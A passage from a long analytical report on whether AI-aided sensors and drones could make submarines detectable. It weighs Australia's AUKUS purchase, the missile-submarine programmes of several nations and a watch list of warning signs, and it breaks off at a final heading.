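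Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI might make submarines easier to detect by helping to discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures. These would make very sensitive magnetometers easier to use at sea, although the magnetometers would still pick up the sea's magnetic noise. In February 2026 they reported no confirmed breakthrough of this kind, and they found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. As OpenAI employees, they have an interest in presenting AI as powerful, but they explicitly avoid predicting dates.

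Cheaper manufacturing could matter even more than better sensors. The network of 3.8 million short-range sensors described earlier would cost about $385 billion at $100,000 each. If automated factories and ships cut the cost of an installed sensor to $1,000, the network would cost less than $4 billion.

The network would still produce about 23,000 false contacts an hour at the false-alarm rate assumed for the smaller networks. If its sensors lasted five years, ships would have to replace about 2,100 a day, which a rival would notice. The rival could also use automated factories to build decoys.

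## The argument over Australia's AUKUS submarines

The forecast that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s is an immediate problem for Australia, which is buying submarines that could serve into the 2080s. Under AUKUS, a 2021 agreement with Britain and the United States, Australia will get conventionally armed, nuclear-powered attack submarines. The forecast was about ballistic-missile submarines, so it may not apply to these boats in the same way.

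### The timetable and the bill

In May 2026 Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, changed the plan so that the country would at first buy only used American boats. According to the United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, three Virginia-class submarines will arrive in 2032, 2035 and 2038, with an option on two more. Five boats of a new British-designed class, SSN-AUKUS, will follow from the early 2040s.

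The used boats should have about 23 years of service left. The table assumes that an SSN-AUKUS arrives every three years from 2042 and lasts 33 years, as a new Virginia does.

| Boats | Arrive | Retire | Share of service before 2050 | Share before 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three used Virginias | 2032 to 2038 | 2055 to 2061 | 65% | 99% |
| Five SSN-AUKUS | 2042 to 2054 | 2075 to 2087 | 9% | 36% |
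| All eight | 2032 to 2054 | 2055 to 2087 | 26% | 55% |

If the oceans became transparent during the 2050s, Australia would have had between a quarter and just over half of the submarine service it is paying for, and would already have spent much of the money. Parker (2026), a former naval officer who specialised in anti-submarine warfare, says in *Why is Australia buying used submarines?* that the usual figure of A$368 billion covers costs up to 2055, including about A$123 billion set aside for overruns. The Australian Government's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026) budgets A$71 billion to A$96 billion for the next decade and calls this the country's largest single investment in a defence capability. Parker puts this budget at 8 to 11% of expected defence spending.

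Marles said in late October that the first boats were still on track for the early 2030s (The Jakarta Post, 2026, *AUKUS on track for Australia subs in early 2030s, Marles says*). Designers finished a major review of SSN-AUKUS three months early (Langford, 2026, *New nuclear sub design review finished ahead of schedule*), and Britain plans to start production in 2027 (Thomas, 2026, *UK confirms SSN-AUKUS will start production in 2027*). The main doubt is about American shipyards, which build about 1.3 Virginias a year, while the US Navy says it needs 2.3. Delays also make transparency a bigger worry because more of the submarines' service would come later. If SSN-AUKUS arrived five years late, the share of its service before 2060 would fall from 36% to 21%.

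### Bradbury's case

Before AUKUS existed, Australians were asking whether new submarines would be obsolete on delivery. In March 2021 Senator Malcolm Roberts asked officials this about the conventional submarines Australia had ordered from France. They said no, according to the defence analyst Marcus Hellyer. The government cancelled the order six months later.

The best-known argument about AUKUS and transparent oceans comes from Roger Bradbury, a complex-systems scientist who led the 2020 study. In *The sub story no one wants to hear*, he argues that submarines have "only one big trick", stealth, and will suddenly become useless once stealth stops working. He compares them to battleships, which could survive long-range gunfire. In his account, torpedoes ended the battleships' dominance within a couple of decades, and their last major engagement was at Jutland in 1916.

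The history of battleships fits a slower decline better. They fought each other as late as October 1944, in the Surigao Strait in the Philippines, and aircraft did more to end the battleship era than torpedo-carrying destroyers did. If submarines declined that slowly, Australia would get most of the service it is paying for.

Bradbury's argument about timing is stronger. In Defence Connect's *Q & A*, an interview recorded soon after the AUKUS announcement, Bradbury points out that commercial electronics improve over a few years, while navies take decades to build and refit submarines. Sensors that use commercial parts could therefore improve many times during the life of one submarine. A navy can give an old submarine new software and decoys, but it can't easily make the hull smaller or the reactor quieter.

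In the interview, Bradbury also goes further than the study did, saying that a worldwide mesh of sensors should be able to follow any large submarine from its home port to its patrol area and back. The study's 80% figure was only for detection, and the interview contains no new evidence for tracking, which is harder.

Some of the physical claims also make submarines seem easier to detect than they are. Bradbury places submarines in the top 100 metres of the sea, or briefly down to 200, and gives a Virginia a top speed of perhaps 40 knots. The United States Studies Centre gives 25 knots and a diving depth of more than 244 metres. A slower, deeper boat leaves a much weaker wake. Bradbury also mentions a detector the size of a shipping container that picked up antineutrinos from a reactor 20 kilometres away. A 20-tonne detector at that distance from a submarine would catch about one antineutrino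 a year, based on the figures in the earlier Gibraltar example. Bradbury does not expect this method to work within 20 years, so the forecast does not depend on it.

In March 2023, members of the study group applied their result to AUKUS in an article that the ANU Reporter, their university's magazine, republished. They warned that Australia might get only about a decade of use from the new class. If their forecast is correct, that is roughly right for the first SSN-AUKUS, but the first Virginia would have at least 18 years. They did not mention their lower figure of 71%, which assumes that geography does not help the searchers. Geography would help searchers a great deal off the Chinese coast, though, so 80% may be the better figure for an Australian boat there.

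The group wrote that if Australia is going to invest in the submarines, it should do so now, before they lose their value. It did not conclude that Australia should cancel them. Bradbury told Defence Connect that Australia has to have submarines until they stop working, which Bradbury did not expect to happen in the 2030s or 2040s.

Many opponents of AUKUS rely on arguments other than ocean transparency. Kampmark (2026), in *The dooming of AUKUS*, doubts that the United States can deliver the boats or that Australia can pay for them. Pearls and Irritations' *The AUKUS mirage* calls for a different plan, but describes predictions of entirely transparent oceans as overstated.

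### What the government and the navy say

In September 2025 Marles announced an order for Ghost Shark, a large underwater drone. A journalist asked whether it was a hedge in case China learned to find Australia's submarines. According to the Australian Department of Defence's transcript, *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), Marles replied that methods of hiding submarines were advancing along with methods of finding them, and that Australia would need both drones and long-range submarines.

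Vice Admiral Mark Hammond, then head of the navy, had been hearing about transparent oceans since he qualified in submarines 31 years earlier, and said that "nothing's really changed". His experience is weak evidence about boats that will serve for another 60 years. By Laplace's rule, 31 years without a breakthrough imply only a 52% chance of another 30 without one.

Hammond's other argument is better. He says everything above the water is already "completely transparent", yet nobody has stopped building ships and aircraft, so being visible doesn't make a weapon useless. But a submarine would lose more than a ship does by becoming visible, because it has few defences once an enemy knows where it is. A warship can shoot down many of the missiles fired at it, and an aircraft can leave quickly.

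Marles and Hammond were both defending a programme they were responsible for, and neither gave any detection ranges. The Australian scholar John Blaxland answers the critics in more detail in a submission to a public inquiry into AUKUS. Laird (2026) summarises the submission in *Undersea Power, Not Submarine Politics*. Blaxland takes the new sensors seriously, including listening arrays across the Sunda, Lombok and Malacca Straits and drones that spend months measuring the water. He recommends that submarines use their own drones as decoys and scouts, and use AI to recognise enemy sensors before coming within their range, while allied forces deceive or disrupt the sensor network.

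Attacking Chinese sensors could help a great deal in a war, but Australia would be unlikely to do so in peacetime. China could therefore spend years recording Australian submarines before a war began.

### Attack submarines are easier to find

Bradbury and colleagues studied missile submarines, which can keep away from the enemy and have no reason to hurry. Australia's boats would be attack submarines, which have to go where the enemy is. *The AUKUS mirage* says they would need to operate near an adversary's home ports, training areas and trade routes.

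Those places are far from Australia. A submarine travelling at 5 knots would take 22 days to reach a patrol area 5,000 kilometres from the base in Western Australia. At 15 knots it would take about a week but make more noise. In the Chinese estimates for the Miyako Strait, a towed array could detect a slow submarine at up to 6 kilometres and a fast one at up to 49.

The shortest routes also pass through straits. The Lombok Strait is about 20 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so one sensor with a 10-kilometre range could cover it. China would have to install the sensor secretly in Indonesian waters, and the submarine could avoid it by taking a slower route through the Pacific.

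Once a submarine is near the enemy's coast, searchers have much less water to cover. In the earlier search example, ten hunters needed 1.7 years for a 95% chance of finding a submarine in 10 million square kilometres. In a coastal area of 100,000 square kilometres, they would need six days.

Cheap drone ships could do some of this work. The Strategist reports that Sea Hunter, the American prototype, followed a conventional submarine from 3.2 kilometres away, and that such vessels cost about US$20 million each. Four could span the Lombok Strait for US$80 million. Covering the South China Sea without gaps would take about 130,000 and cost US$2.6 trillion. But if the range is 18 kilometres, as a Chinese estimate suggests, about 4,200 would be enough and would cost US$83 billion. China could afford that over a decade, although in a war its enemies could easily see and sink the vessels.

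A Virginia has one advantage over a missile submarine because it displaces less than half as much water. If its magnetism is proportional to its size, a magnetic detector's range against it is about a quarter shorter. This advantage is small compared with the effects of speed and location.

### Australia can afford to lose some of them

An enemy that finds one Australian submarine can sink only that one. The others can then move away or change their routes, and the loss does not destroy a nuclear deterrent. The US Navy lost 52 submarines in the Second World War and kept sending others out.

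Australia will be less able to absorb losses, especially at first. Until SSN-AUKUS arrives, Australia will have at most three nuclear-powered boats, with perhaps one at sea on an ordinary day. Sinking that boat would kill about 130 people and destroy a third of the force. If the three boats made six wartime patrols a year between them, each with a 10% risk of loss, the chance of losing none in a year would be 53%. A government might accept that risk to stop an invasion fleet, but probably not for routine surveillance.

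An attack submarine can also do its job before anyone finds it. Parker expects Australia to use its boats mainly against ships and other submarines. If a crew torpedoes a troop ship and the enemy finds the submarine an hour later, that is too late to protect the ship. A missile submarine, by contrast, has to stay hidden for its whole patrol.

### What would make the purchase a mistake?

The critics would be right if, early in the Australian boats' lives, China could usually detect them in the waters where they have to fight and sink them before they did much damage, even if the rest of the ocean did not become transparent. Local transparency in the 2040s would ruin most of the investment, whereas in the 2070s it would affect only the last years of SSN-AUKUS.

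The first part is plausible and fits Seif's forecast for chokepoints. But the date is a guess, because nobody has published a detection range or loss rate for Virginia-class boats off the Chinese coast.

The critics would also have to show that something else would do better for the same money in the same sea.

| Option | Against better sonar | Against magnetic, wake or radar detection | Main drawback |
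|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered submarine | Reactor machinery always makes some noise | Large steel hull, and a wake if it moves fast near the surface | Cost |
| Conventional submarine | Nearly silent on batteries, loud on diesel engines | Steel hull, and a mast above water when recharging | Slow over long distances |
| Underwater drone | Small, and quiet on batteries | Small hull | Few weapons, poor communication |
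| Patrol aircraft | Sonar is no threat | Already visible on radar | Vulnerable near enemy bases |

Conventional submarines would fare better only if the improvement came in passive sonar. Sanchez expects that improvement, but thinks it will be gradual. Bradbury expects sensors of many kinds, including magnetic ones, which would also detect a conventional submarine's steel hull. A conventional boat on a 5,000-kilometre journey would also have to raise its mast repeatedly to run its diesel engines. Blaxland argues that such boats can't match the range and endurance that Australia's distances require. They might still be useful as insurance. *Hedging our bets* (Gray, 2026) examines a Japanese option for managing the risks in the AUKUS plan.

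Drones are a more serious alternative. The A$1.7 billion Ghost Shark contract covers "dozens" of them, along with development and support. If "dozens" means at least 24, each costs no more than about A$71 million. At that price, the lowest estimate of the submarine budget for this decade would buy about 1,000. A navy could also lose many of them without losing any crew. But Marles would not say whether a Ghost Shark can hunt submarines, and a drone that needs human permission to fire depends on a communications link that an enemy can jam.

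Any replacement would also have to arrive in time. Australia's Collins-class submarines entered service between 1996 and 2003 and will retire before SSN-AUKUS is ready. Parker notes that a new purchase would take years to negotiate, and France, the obvious alternative supplier of nuclear-powered boats, can take more than a decade to build one.

None of the alternatives is clearly better near the Chinese coast. The critics have a stronger case if growing Chinese surveillance forces Australia to use its nuclear-powered submarines mainly closer to home, because it would then have paid for range and endurance that it seldom needed. Around the Indonesian straits, aircraft from Australian bases, drones and seabed sensors could do much of the submarines' work, and AUKUS forces already use AI to process data from their sonar buoys. The United States Studies Centre considers Chinese submarines easier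 to detect than American ones, so better sensors would probably help Australia there.

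## What continued spending on missile submarines shows

The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China are all building or developing new missile submarines, and India is expanding its small fleet. Their governments know things that outside analysts do not, because they have secret measurements of their own boats' noise and most of them also hunt other countries' submarines. One argument is that they would spend the money on something else if they expected missile submarines to become easy to find, so their purchases are indirect evidence of what they know.

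Stefanick makes the weaker claim that the United States, Russia and China value the survival of their missile submarines enough to pay for it. They can do so without being sure that the submarines will stay hard to find.

### The programmes

| Programme | Boats | Cost | First boat | Planned retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Columbia class | 12 | $126.5 billion in 2025 prices | First patrol in late 2030 or 2031 | Last boat about 2084 |
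| British Dreadnought class | 4 | £31 billion, plus £10 billion for overruns | In service in the early 2030s | No date, but well after 2050 |
| French Invincible class | 4 | No public total | Delivery at the end of 2037 | No date; 2077 to 2092 if each serves 40 years |
| Russian Borei class | 10 | Not public | In service since 2013 | Not public |
| Chinese Type 096 | Not public | Not public | Late 2020s or 2030s | Not public |
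| Indian Arihant class and successors | 3 so far | Not public | First patrol announced in 2018 | Not public |

The American cost of about $10.5 billion a boat comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). It is probably a little low by now, because *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that costs have risen again and are close to the programme's official limit. It also puts delivery of the first boat in March 2029, at least 18 months behind schedule. The Navy promised delivery by 2028, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Acceleration plan pulls first Columbia sub delivery back to 2028, 65% complete* (2026), but GAO found that the shipbuilders had not yet shown the steady improvement this would require.

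The British figure comes from a minister's answer to Parliament, reported by the UK Defence Journal. By October 2025 the programme had used £3.37 billion of the money set aside for overruns, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trident Submarines* (2025). In July 2026 the government announced £8.4 billion for the boats, but the Ministry of Defence told Janes (2026) that this money was already in the budget, which suggests the announcement did not reflect new confidence in the programme.

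France plans to receive a new missile submarine every five years from 2037, according to *SSBN 3G*, an interview published by the shipbuilder Naval Group. The fourth would arrive around 2052. The French Senate reports a €487 million increase for nuclear deterrence in the 2026 budget, but that covers more than submarines.

### Old decisions and money already spent

The Pentagon began studying a replacement for its current Ohio-class submarines in 2007. It called the project a "sea-based strategic deterrent" because the replacement might not have been a submarine. In 2008 its head of acquisition, John Young, decided that it would be, barring some discovery. The Pentagon approved technology development in January 2011 and detailed design in January 2017. The decision to build another submarine therefore predates most of the AI and drones in the present debate.

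Governments have had chances to change their minds since then. In November 2025 the US Navy ordered $2.3 billion of materials for five more boats, and France began the contract that covers building its first. But a government that has already paid for part of a programme might well finish it despite growing doubts, because the remaining cost is lower. Britain had spent £17.4 billion on the Dreadnoughts by March 2024, according to Naval Technology's *UK adds £5.9bn to the Dreadnought SSBN programme*. If the £31 billion estimate held, finishing them would cost another £13.6 billion, or £3.4 billion a boat, compared with nearly £8 billion a boat for the whole programme.

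A decision with no money behind it yet should be more revealing. *The Defence Investment Plan* (Ministry of Defence, 2026) commits Britain to start defining a replacement for the Dreadnoughts before the current Parliament ends. The replacement would enter service well after 2050, so the commitment could reflect confidence in submarines that far ahead. It could also reflect concern for the shipyards. The UK Defence Journal links the early start to the gap in orders after the last class, when British yards lost skills that took decades to rebuild. The plan also doesn't specify what form the replacement will take, and defining a requirement costs little and leaves the government free to choose something other than a submarine.

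### Do shipyards explain it?

Cancelling the boats would be painful for any government, whatever its scientists thought about sonar, partly because of the jobs involved. The Royal Navy's *£8.4bn injection into Dreadnoughts to carry nuclear deterrent programme into 2030s* (2026) puts the number of British jobs in military nuclear work at 47,000 and projects 65,000 by 2030. It quotes Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who said on a visit to the yard in July that security is also "about who builds it, and who benefits from it".

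Protecting jobs helps explain why countries keep building submarines, but it is a weaker explanation for why they build missile submarines. American yards build too few Virginia-class attack submarines for the Navy, and cancelling the Columbia-class missile submarines would free workers to build more. The Navy has nonetheless ranked Columbia first among its programmes since 2013 and gives it priority for money and labour. It is giving up attack submarines that it badly wants, so keeping the yards busy can't be its main reason for building Columbia.

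### What the buyers can and cannot know

A navy can measure the noise of its own submarine, but it can't test the submarine against a rival's secret sensor. The Soviet Union kept buying missile submarines while the US Navy was following them, so anyone judging those boats by Soviet spending would have thought them much safer than they were.

American officials have limited their assurances to the near term. Pentagon officials with access to secret information wrote in a 2018 review, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that missile submarines on patrol were at present "virtually undetectable" and faced no credible near-term threat. They made no promise about the 2060s, and they said they would hedge against better anti-submarine warfare.

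The six countries buying missile submarines did not all judge the danger of detection independently. Britain leases its missiles from the United States, shares the design of the missile compartment and uses American reactor technology. If the United States has misjudged the danger, Britain may well have made the same mistake. Russia and China can protect their submarines in bastions, so their spending is weak evidence of whether a submarine can hide in the open ocean.

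China's purchases are also very weak evidence about its own sensors. Even if China had a secret way to find American submarines, it would still want missile submarines of its own as long as it thought the United States couldn't find them.

Governments are also buying equipment to find submarines. The United States is replacing its five ocean surveillance ships, which tow long listening arrays, although GAO reports that the first new one has slipped four years to 2031. Britain and China are paying for sensor networks. These purchases don't prove that missile submarines can be found, just as buying missile submarines doesn't prove that they can't. A government that is unsure whether missile submarines will stay hidden has good reason to buy both, and the detection equipment is also meant to find attack submarines.

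### A less safe boat may still be the best choice

The United States could expect the oceans to become far more dangerous for missile submarines and still want them. Suppose an enemy had a 50% chance of sinking each American missile submarine at sea. If eight Columbia-class boats were at sea, four would survive on average. Each boat has 16 missiles, which would carry about 72 warheads at the present average per missile, so the four survivors would have nearly 300. If the sinkings were independent, the enemy would have only a 0.4% chance of sinking all eight boats. Land-based missiles in silos might survive at a lower rate.

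The calculation changes if one new sensor exposes every boat at once. It is also very different for Britain, which may have only one boat at sea. If that boat has a 50% chance of being lost, so does Britain's entire ability to retaliate. Buying Dreadnoughts therefore seems to require more confidence that submarines will stay hidden than buying Columbias does. But Britain has no land-based missiles or bombers to fall back on, and it might prefer the risk to the expense of building an alternative from nothing.

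### Spending that would reveal more

A government that expected its submarines to become easy to find in the 2030s would be reluctant to invest in its old ones. The US Navy plans to extend the lives of up to five Ohio-class submarines in case their Columbia-class replacements are late. In 2025 Congress also provided $62 million to let Ohio-class boats carry more missiles again. The US had closed four of the 24 launch tubes on each boat to meet arms control limits, and reopening them all would add 56 missiles across the 14 boats. The $62 million is a tiny sum, however, and the decision came from Congress, which may have cared more about the number of warheads than about stealth.

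Each Columbia-class submarine will have 16 launch tubes, compared with the Ohio's original 24. The twelve boats will have 192 tubes in total, 31% fewer than the 280 that the Ohio class was using. The Navy chose 16 tubes largely to save money, but worry about detection may also have played a part. Putting fewer missiles on each boat limits the damage if an enemy finds one, and in 2011 General Robert Kehler, who then commanded American nuclear forces, listed future anti-submarine warfare among the considerations.

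A congressional commission recommended in 2023 that the United States build more than 12 Columbia-class submarines. Buying more boats would be just as ambiguous, because it could reflect either confidence in submarines or a fear that more of them will be lost.

### What the new boats are built to withstand

The submarines' designs are more informative than the spending totals, because the buyers had options that looked cheaper. The US Navy considered adapting the Virginia class and restarting the Ohio design. It rejected the Virginia version partly because that version lacked a drive that could move a much larger hull quietly, and the Ohio version partly because it couldn't be made quiet enough. The Columbia class, which it chose instead, will have an electric drive that the Navy expects to be quieter than the usual mechanical one. The Navy also rejected a smaller missile, because its shorter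 range would have forced the submarines to travel further to their patrol areas and made them less safe.

Naval Group says French boats will have a new acoustic coating, better sonar and a weaker magnetic signature. Theatrum Belli's *Le premier SNLE de 3e génération s’appellera « L’Invincible »* gives their missiles' range as about 10,000 kilometres. The weaker magnetic signature suggests that France takes sensors other than sonar seriously. Halving a hull's magnetism would shorten a magnetic detector's range by about a fifth, under the cube law described earlier.

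These designs make most sense if the buyers expect sensors to improve and think they can keep up. A government would have little reason to pay for quieter boats if it thought its present ones would stay hidden whatever happened. It would also gain little from an electric drive if it expected satellites or magnetometers to expose every submarine.

The larger size of the new boats is weak evidence that navies are unconcerned about magnetic detection. The Columbia displaces 11% more than the Ohio, but if a hull's magnetism grows in proportion to its displacement, the extra size lengthens the magnetic detection range by only about 4%. Spending on decoys would be more informative, since a navy needs them most when it expects hunters to get close, but navies have good reason to keep that spending secret.

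### Hedges on land and in the air

The United States is developing a new land-based missile, Sentinel, and a new nuclear cruise missile for its bombers. Both would still work if the oceans became transparent. But the country has kept land-based missiles and bombers alongside its submarines since the 1960s, so replacing these weapons is not a new sign of doubt that submarines can stay hidden. A large shift of warheads from submarines to land-based missiles and bombers would be a sign of such doubt.

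The Navy is also developing a nuclear cruise missile, due in September 2034, for Virginia-class submarines. An enemy would then have many more nuclear-armed submarines to find. That helps if the danger is an enemy following a few missile submarines, but it helps much less if new sensors expose submarines of every kind.

Britain has hedged more recently, with a Ministry of Defence plan to buy F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission. This would give British pilots a nuclear role again, but the bombs would be American and under American control, so the aircraft couldn't replace a British second strike. A British land-based missile would be much stronger evidence that the government had begun to doubt its submarines. The ministry expects nuclear programmes to take about 20% to 25% of its budget, and most of the money it has itemised is for submarines.

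### The 2030s and the 2060s

The more of the boats' service would come before a given decade, the less their purchase shows about that decade. The table assumes that one Columbia enters service each year from 2031 to 2042 and that each serves the planned 42 years.

| If the boats became easy to find in | Share of planned service already completed |
|---|---|
| 2040 | 9% |
| 2050 | 32% |
| 2060 | 56% |
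| 2070 | 80% |

A government that expected its missile submarines to lose their ability to hide by 2040 would be buying 12 of them for less than a tenth of their service. If it expected this in 2060, it would still get more than half of their service, including all the years for which it has no replacement ready.

The likelihood-ratio method used earlier for navies' silence shows the difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Washington secretly expects its submarines to be exposed in the 2030s. Suppose also that it would continue the programme 30% of the time if it expected this, and 95% of the time if it expected them to stay safe. Seeing the programme continue then lowers the 10% to about 3%. If the 10% chance were instead that Washington expects exposure in the 2060s, it might continue 90% of the time even with that expectation, and the chance would fall only to 9.5%. These inputs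 are guesses, and the results are only about what officials believe, and those beliefs may be wrong.

The distant retirement dates add almost no evidence. The Navy designed the Ohio class to last 30 years and later extended that to 42, and a future government could just as easily retire the Columbias early. The Navy doesn't plan to order the twelfth Columbia until 2035, and France's fourth boat is more than 25 years away. So American, British and French spending is moderate evidence that those governments expect their missile submarines to survive the 2030s. For the 2060s and later, it mainly shows that they want to keep the option of operating them.

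## Signs that missile submarines are becoming detectable

Outsiders can't test a navy's sensors, but most ways of making the open ocean transparent would produce visible signs years in advance. Engineers would have to test the sensors at sea, factories would have to build them in large numbers, and ships would have to deploy them. The country that owns the submarines might also start protecting them differently.

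The watch list below is for American missile submarines in the open ocean, the hardest case for detection. Its thresholds and warning times are rough estimates. "Warning" is the time between when a sign appears and when an enemy could threaten the whole fleet.

| Sign | What would count | Warning | Other causes | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at sea | Three trials in different waters detect a slow submarine below 200 m from at least 20 km, with at most one false alarm per sensor every 40 days | 10 years or more | An easy or cooperative target | No known public trial meets this |
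| Algorithms in unfamiliar seas | Accuracy falls by less than 5 points in new waters, with submarines among the targets | 10 years or more | Port security, shipping, fisheries | Improving, but tested on surface ships |
| Long-endurance drones | An underwater drone secretly follows a submarine at 5 knots for three weeks | 5 to 10 years | Minelaying, seabed surveys | Enough range on paper; trailing unproven |
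| Quiet communication | A submerged drone reports over 100 km without the submarine hearing it | 5 to 10 years | Offshore industry | Short distances, or by messenger |
| Mass sensor orders | One country orders at least 10,000 long-lasting sensors for deep water | 3 to 10 years | Earthquake warning, cable protection | Networks described earlier are much smaller |
| Laying and repair ships | Ten or more ships work for years in patrol waters | 3 to 10 years | Internet cables, seabed mining | A suspected drone-carrying ship under construction in China |
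| Frequent satellite coverage | Radar images of whole oceans every six hours, with proven detection of deep boats | Perhaps none | Ship tracking, mapping | More satellites, no proven detection |
| Escorts or bastions | The United States, Britain or France guards its boats throughout their patrols | Little or none | A crisis, or threats near port | American boats still patrolled alone in 2025 |
| Patrol areas and alert rates | A lasting change that repairs, staffing and new missiles can't explain | Little or none | Politics, a shortage of boats | Unclear, because patrol areas are secret |
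| Crash decoy programme | A navy gives every missile submarine new long-range decoys within three years | Up to 5 years | Training, attack submarines | Unclear, because navies hide this work |
| Limits on submarine hunting | A nuclear power formally proposes them | Unclear | Fear of accidental escalation | A scholar has suggested them |

### Detection and recognition

The false-alarm limit in the first row is based on the operators' workload. About 9,600 sensors with a 20-kilometre range could cover ten million square kilometres. If each raised one false alarm every 40 days, the network would produce 240 a day. Checking that many took 80 hours in the earlier example.

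Some older results already meet the range requirement, but against other targets. In 2020 The Strategist described a technique from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that uses natural sound channels in the sea. The active version could locate man-made objects as short as 10 metres within an area 100 kilometres in diameter, if the operators knew the objects' resonant frequencies. The passive version detected quiet diesel-electric vessels over areas about 200 kilometres across, but those vessels were on the surface. Similar results against a deep, slow submarine, with false alarms counted, would be a serious warning.

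Recognition of ships by their sound is improving faster in unfamiliar waters. Hu, Ding and Jiang (2026), in *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation*, took classifiers trained on one collection of ship recordings and tested them on another, made in different waters with different equipment. An ordinary classifier identified the type of ship correctly 47% of the time on the unfamiliar recordings, compared with 69% on recordings from its original collection that were altered to simulate changes in the sea. A new method that adjusts itself as recordings arrive reached 75% on the unfamiliar recordings.

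That figure covers only ship types the classifier knew. When it also had to reject unfamiliar ships and background noise, its combined score was 57 out of 100. A classifier that correctly named 57% of the familiar ships and rejected 57% of everything else would get that score. Several earlier methods failed because they adjusted to the latest batch of sound. A passing ship can fill a whole batch, so they adjusted to the ship as well as to the sea, and their accuracy fell from about 72% to 42%. This problem would also matter in a submarine hunt.

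*From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026) reports that a model adapted from speech recognition still recognised passenger ships in new waters, where a conventional network failed. But every recording in that test came from a passenger ship, so a model biased towards the answer "passenger ship" would also have done well.

To follow one submarine through scattered contacts, a navy has to recognise it each time. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (Tyagi, 2026) tested a program that tries to do this from underwater recordings, using 40 surface ships. The program's first choice was the right ship in 25% of cases, and combining it with a more traditional method raised this to 35%. That is far better than guessing, but too unreliable for targeting. Extra training on recordings from a second network of microphones did not improve its results for ships that were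 not in its training recordings.

Navies can shorten the time a detection program takes to learn a new sound. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes the July trial of Lockheed Martin's system near Hawaii, in which helicopters dropped sonar buoys and operators on the ground retrained the AI on new sounds in minutes. Faster retraining would help once a navy had recorded an unfamiliar submarine, but the buoys would still have to be close enough to pick it up.

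### Drones that can keep up

Of these signs, long-endurance drones have advanced the most. The table combines figures from Horowitz and Strachan with a test reported in Marine Technology News' *Cellula Robotics, DRDC Advance Long-Endurance AUV Development Through Sustained* (2026). The third column shows how long a submarine moving at 5 knots would take to cover each range.

| Drone | Range | Longest possible trail at 5 knots | Status |
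|---|---|---|---|
| UUV-300, China | 834 km | 4 days | Exhibited in 2024 |
| Ghost Shark, Australia | 1,600 km | 7 days | Ordered in 2025 |
| Envoy, Canada | 2,023 km | 9 days | Covered this distance in a test |
| Guardian, from Envoy's maker | 5,000 km | 22 days | Stated range |
| Orca, United States | 12,000 km | 54 days | About five years late |
| Two 40-metre designs, China | 18,500 km | 83 days | On test in 2025 |

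The Chinese drones could in theory follow a missile submarine through an entire 77-day patrol, but published ranges often assume a low speed, and a drone uses much more energy when it travels faster. Envoy ran for 16 days in its test, but it averaged only 5.3 kilometres an hour, or just under 3 knots. If most of its energy went into overcoming drag, at 5 knots it would travel about 650 kilometres and run out of energy in three days. It could follow a submarine moving at 3 knots much more easily, at least until the crew sped up.

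Horowitz's figures for the large drones cover size, speed and range, but not how loud they are or how far away they can detect sound. Bruce Jones of Brookings told O'Connor there is no real way to know whether the drones China has displayed are operational or a form of misdirection.

Orca's delay is only slight evidence that large underwater drones are impractical, because the stop-and-start American approach to them that Jones describes could have delayed even a workable design. He says the United States has no major operational programme for them now, but that this could change quickly. In March the Pentagon chose Anduril to build another very large one.

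Communication is further behind. The Strategist described cheap modems from Newcastle University that send data by sound over up to 2 kilometres, compared with the 100 kilometres in the watch list. A drone can also release a smaller drone to carry data to the surface, which two companies demonstrated with Envoy in 2022, according to Strachan. But a drone that reported this way every six hours for three weeks would need 84 smaller drones, unless it could recover and reuse them.

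### Factories, ships and satellites

Mass orders of sensors are a reliable sign only if the sensors are meant to last. Navies routinely buy sonar buoys in bulk, but these stop working within hours or days. The useful details in a contract are the sensor's lifetime, its working depth and where the navy plans to put it. The Chinese and British network budgets described earlier would pay for a few thousand sensors at most, though other contracts may exist.

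Cables would be even harder to hide. In a honeycomb of 38,500 sensors, each with a 10-kilometre range, neighbouring sensors would be about 17 kilometres apart, so connecting them all would take roughly 670,000 kilometres of cable. If each ship could lay 100 kilometres a day for 200 days a year, ten ships would need more than three years. Sensors without cables would avoid this work, but ships would have to replace them as their batteries ran out.

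O'Connor reports that satellite images show a large ship being built in Shanghai that analysts believe can launch and recover underwater drones. China is also surveying large areas of the western Pacific seabed. The ship and the surveys would both help in hunting submarines, but so far local surveillance and seabed mining explain them just as well. It would be much harder to explain several such ships working for years near American patrol waters in those ways.

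Frequent satellite coverage is, on its own, weak evidence that missile submarines are becoming detectable. A radar satellite that images a strip 100 kilometres wide covers about 2.5 million square kilometres an hour, so it needs more than eight days to cover the Earth once. Covering it every six hours would take at least 34 such satellites, but a country might build that many just to follow ships. Stefanick found no evidence that satellites can reliably detect deep, slow missile submarines, however often they pass overhead. If someone did find a way, the satellites might already be in orbit, leaving almost no further warning.

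### How navies behave

Behavioural signs show what a government believes, which may be wrong. They can also come late. Soviet missile submarines retreated to bastions only once longer-range missiles allowed it, about a decade after American arrays began to detect Soviet nuclear boats. The United States could not react to John Walker's spying before discovering it.

Peck (2026), in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones*, reports that the US Navy wants better ways to protect its missile submarines and their shore bases from drones and anti-tank rockets. Those weapons threaten a boat in port or on the surface, so wanting more protection from them doesn't necessarily mean that the navy expects an enemy to find its submarines at sea. Escorts that stayed with submerged boats in the open ocean would be a sign that it does, and would be a costly change for the US Navy.

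Changes in patrols have even more possible causes. British patrols have become much longer since the 1970s, but a shortage of available boats can explain that. A navy might also move its patrols because it has a longer-range missile. Warming might be another reason, since the projections in *Climate Change and Military Power* suggest it could make some waters better hiding places than others.

Fear of an accident can lead to proposals to limit submarine hunting. Stefanick quotes the scholar David Logan, who suggests that the United States might need to limit operations against Chinese missile submarines to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation. American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines could accidentally threaten the missile submarines. The proposal suggests that Chinese missile submarines may be vulnerable in some waters, but it is not evidence that American ones are.

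### Which signs matter most

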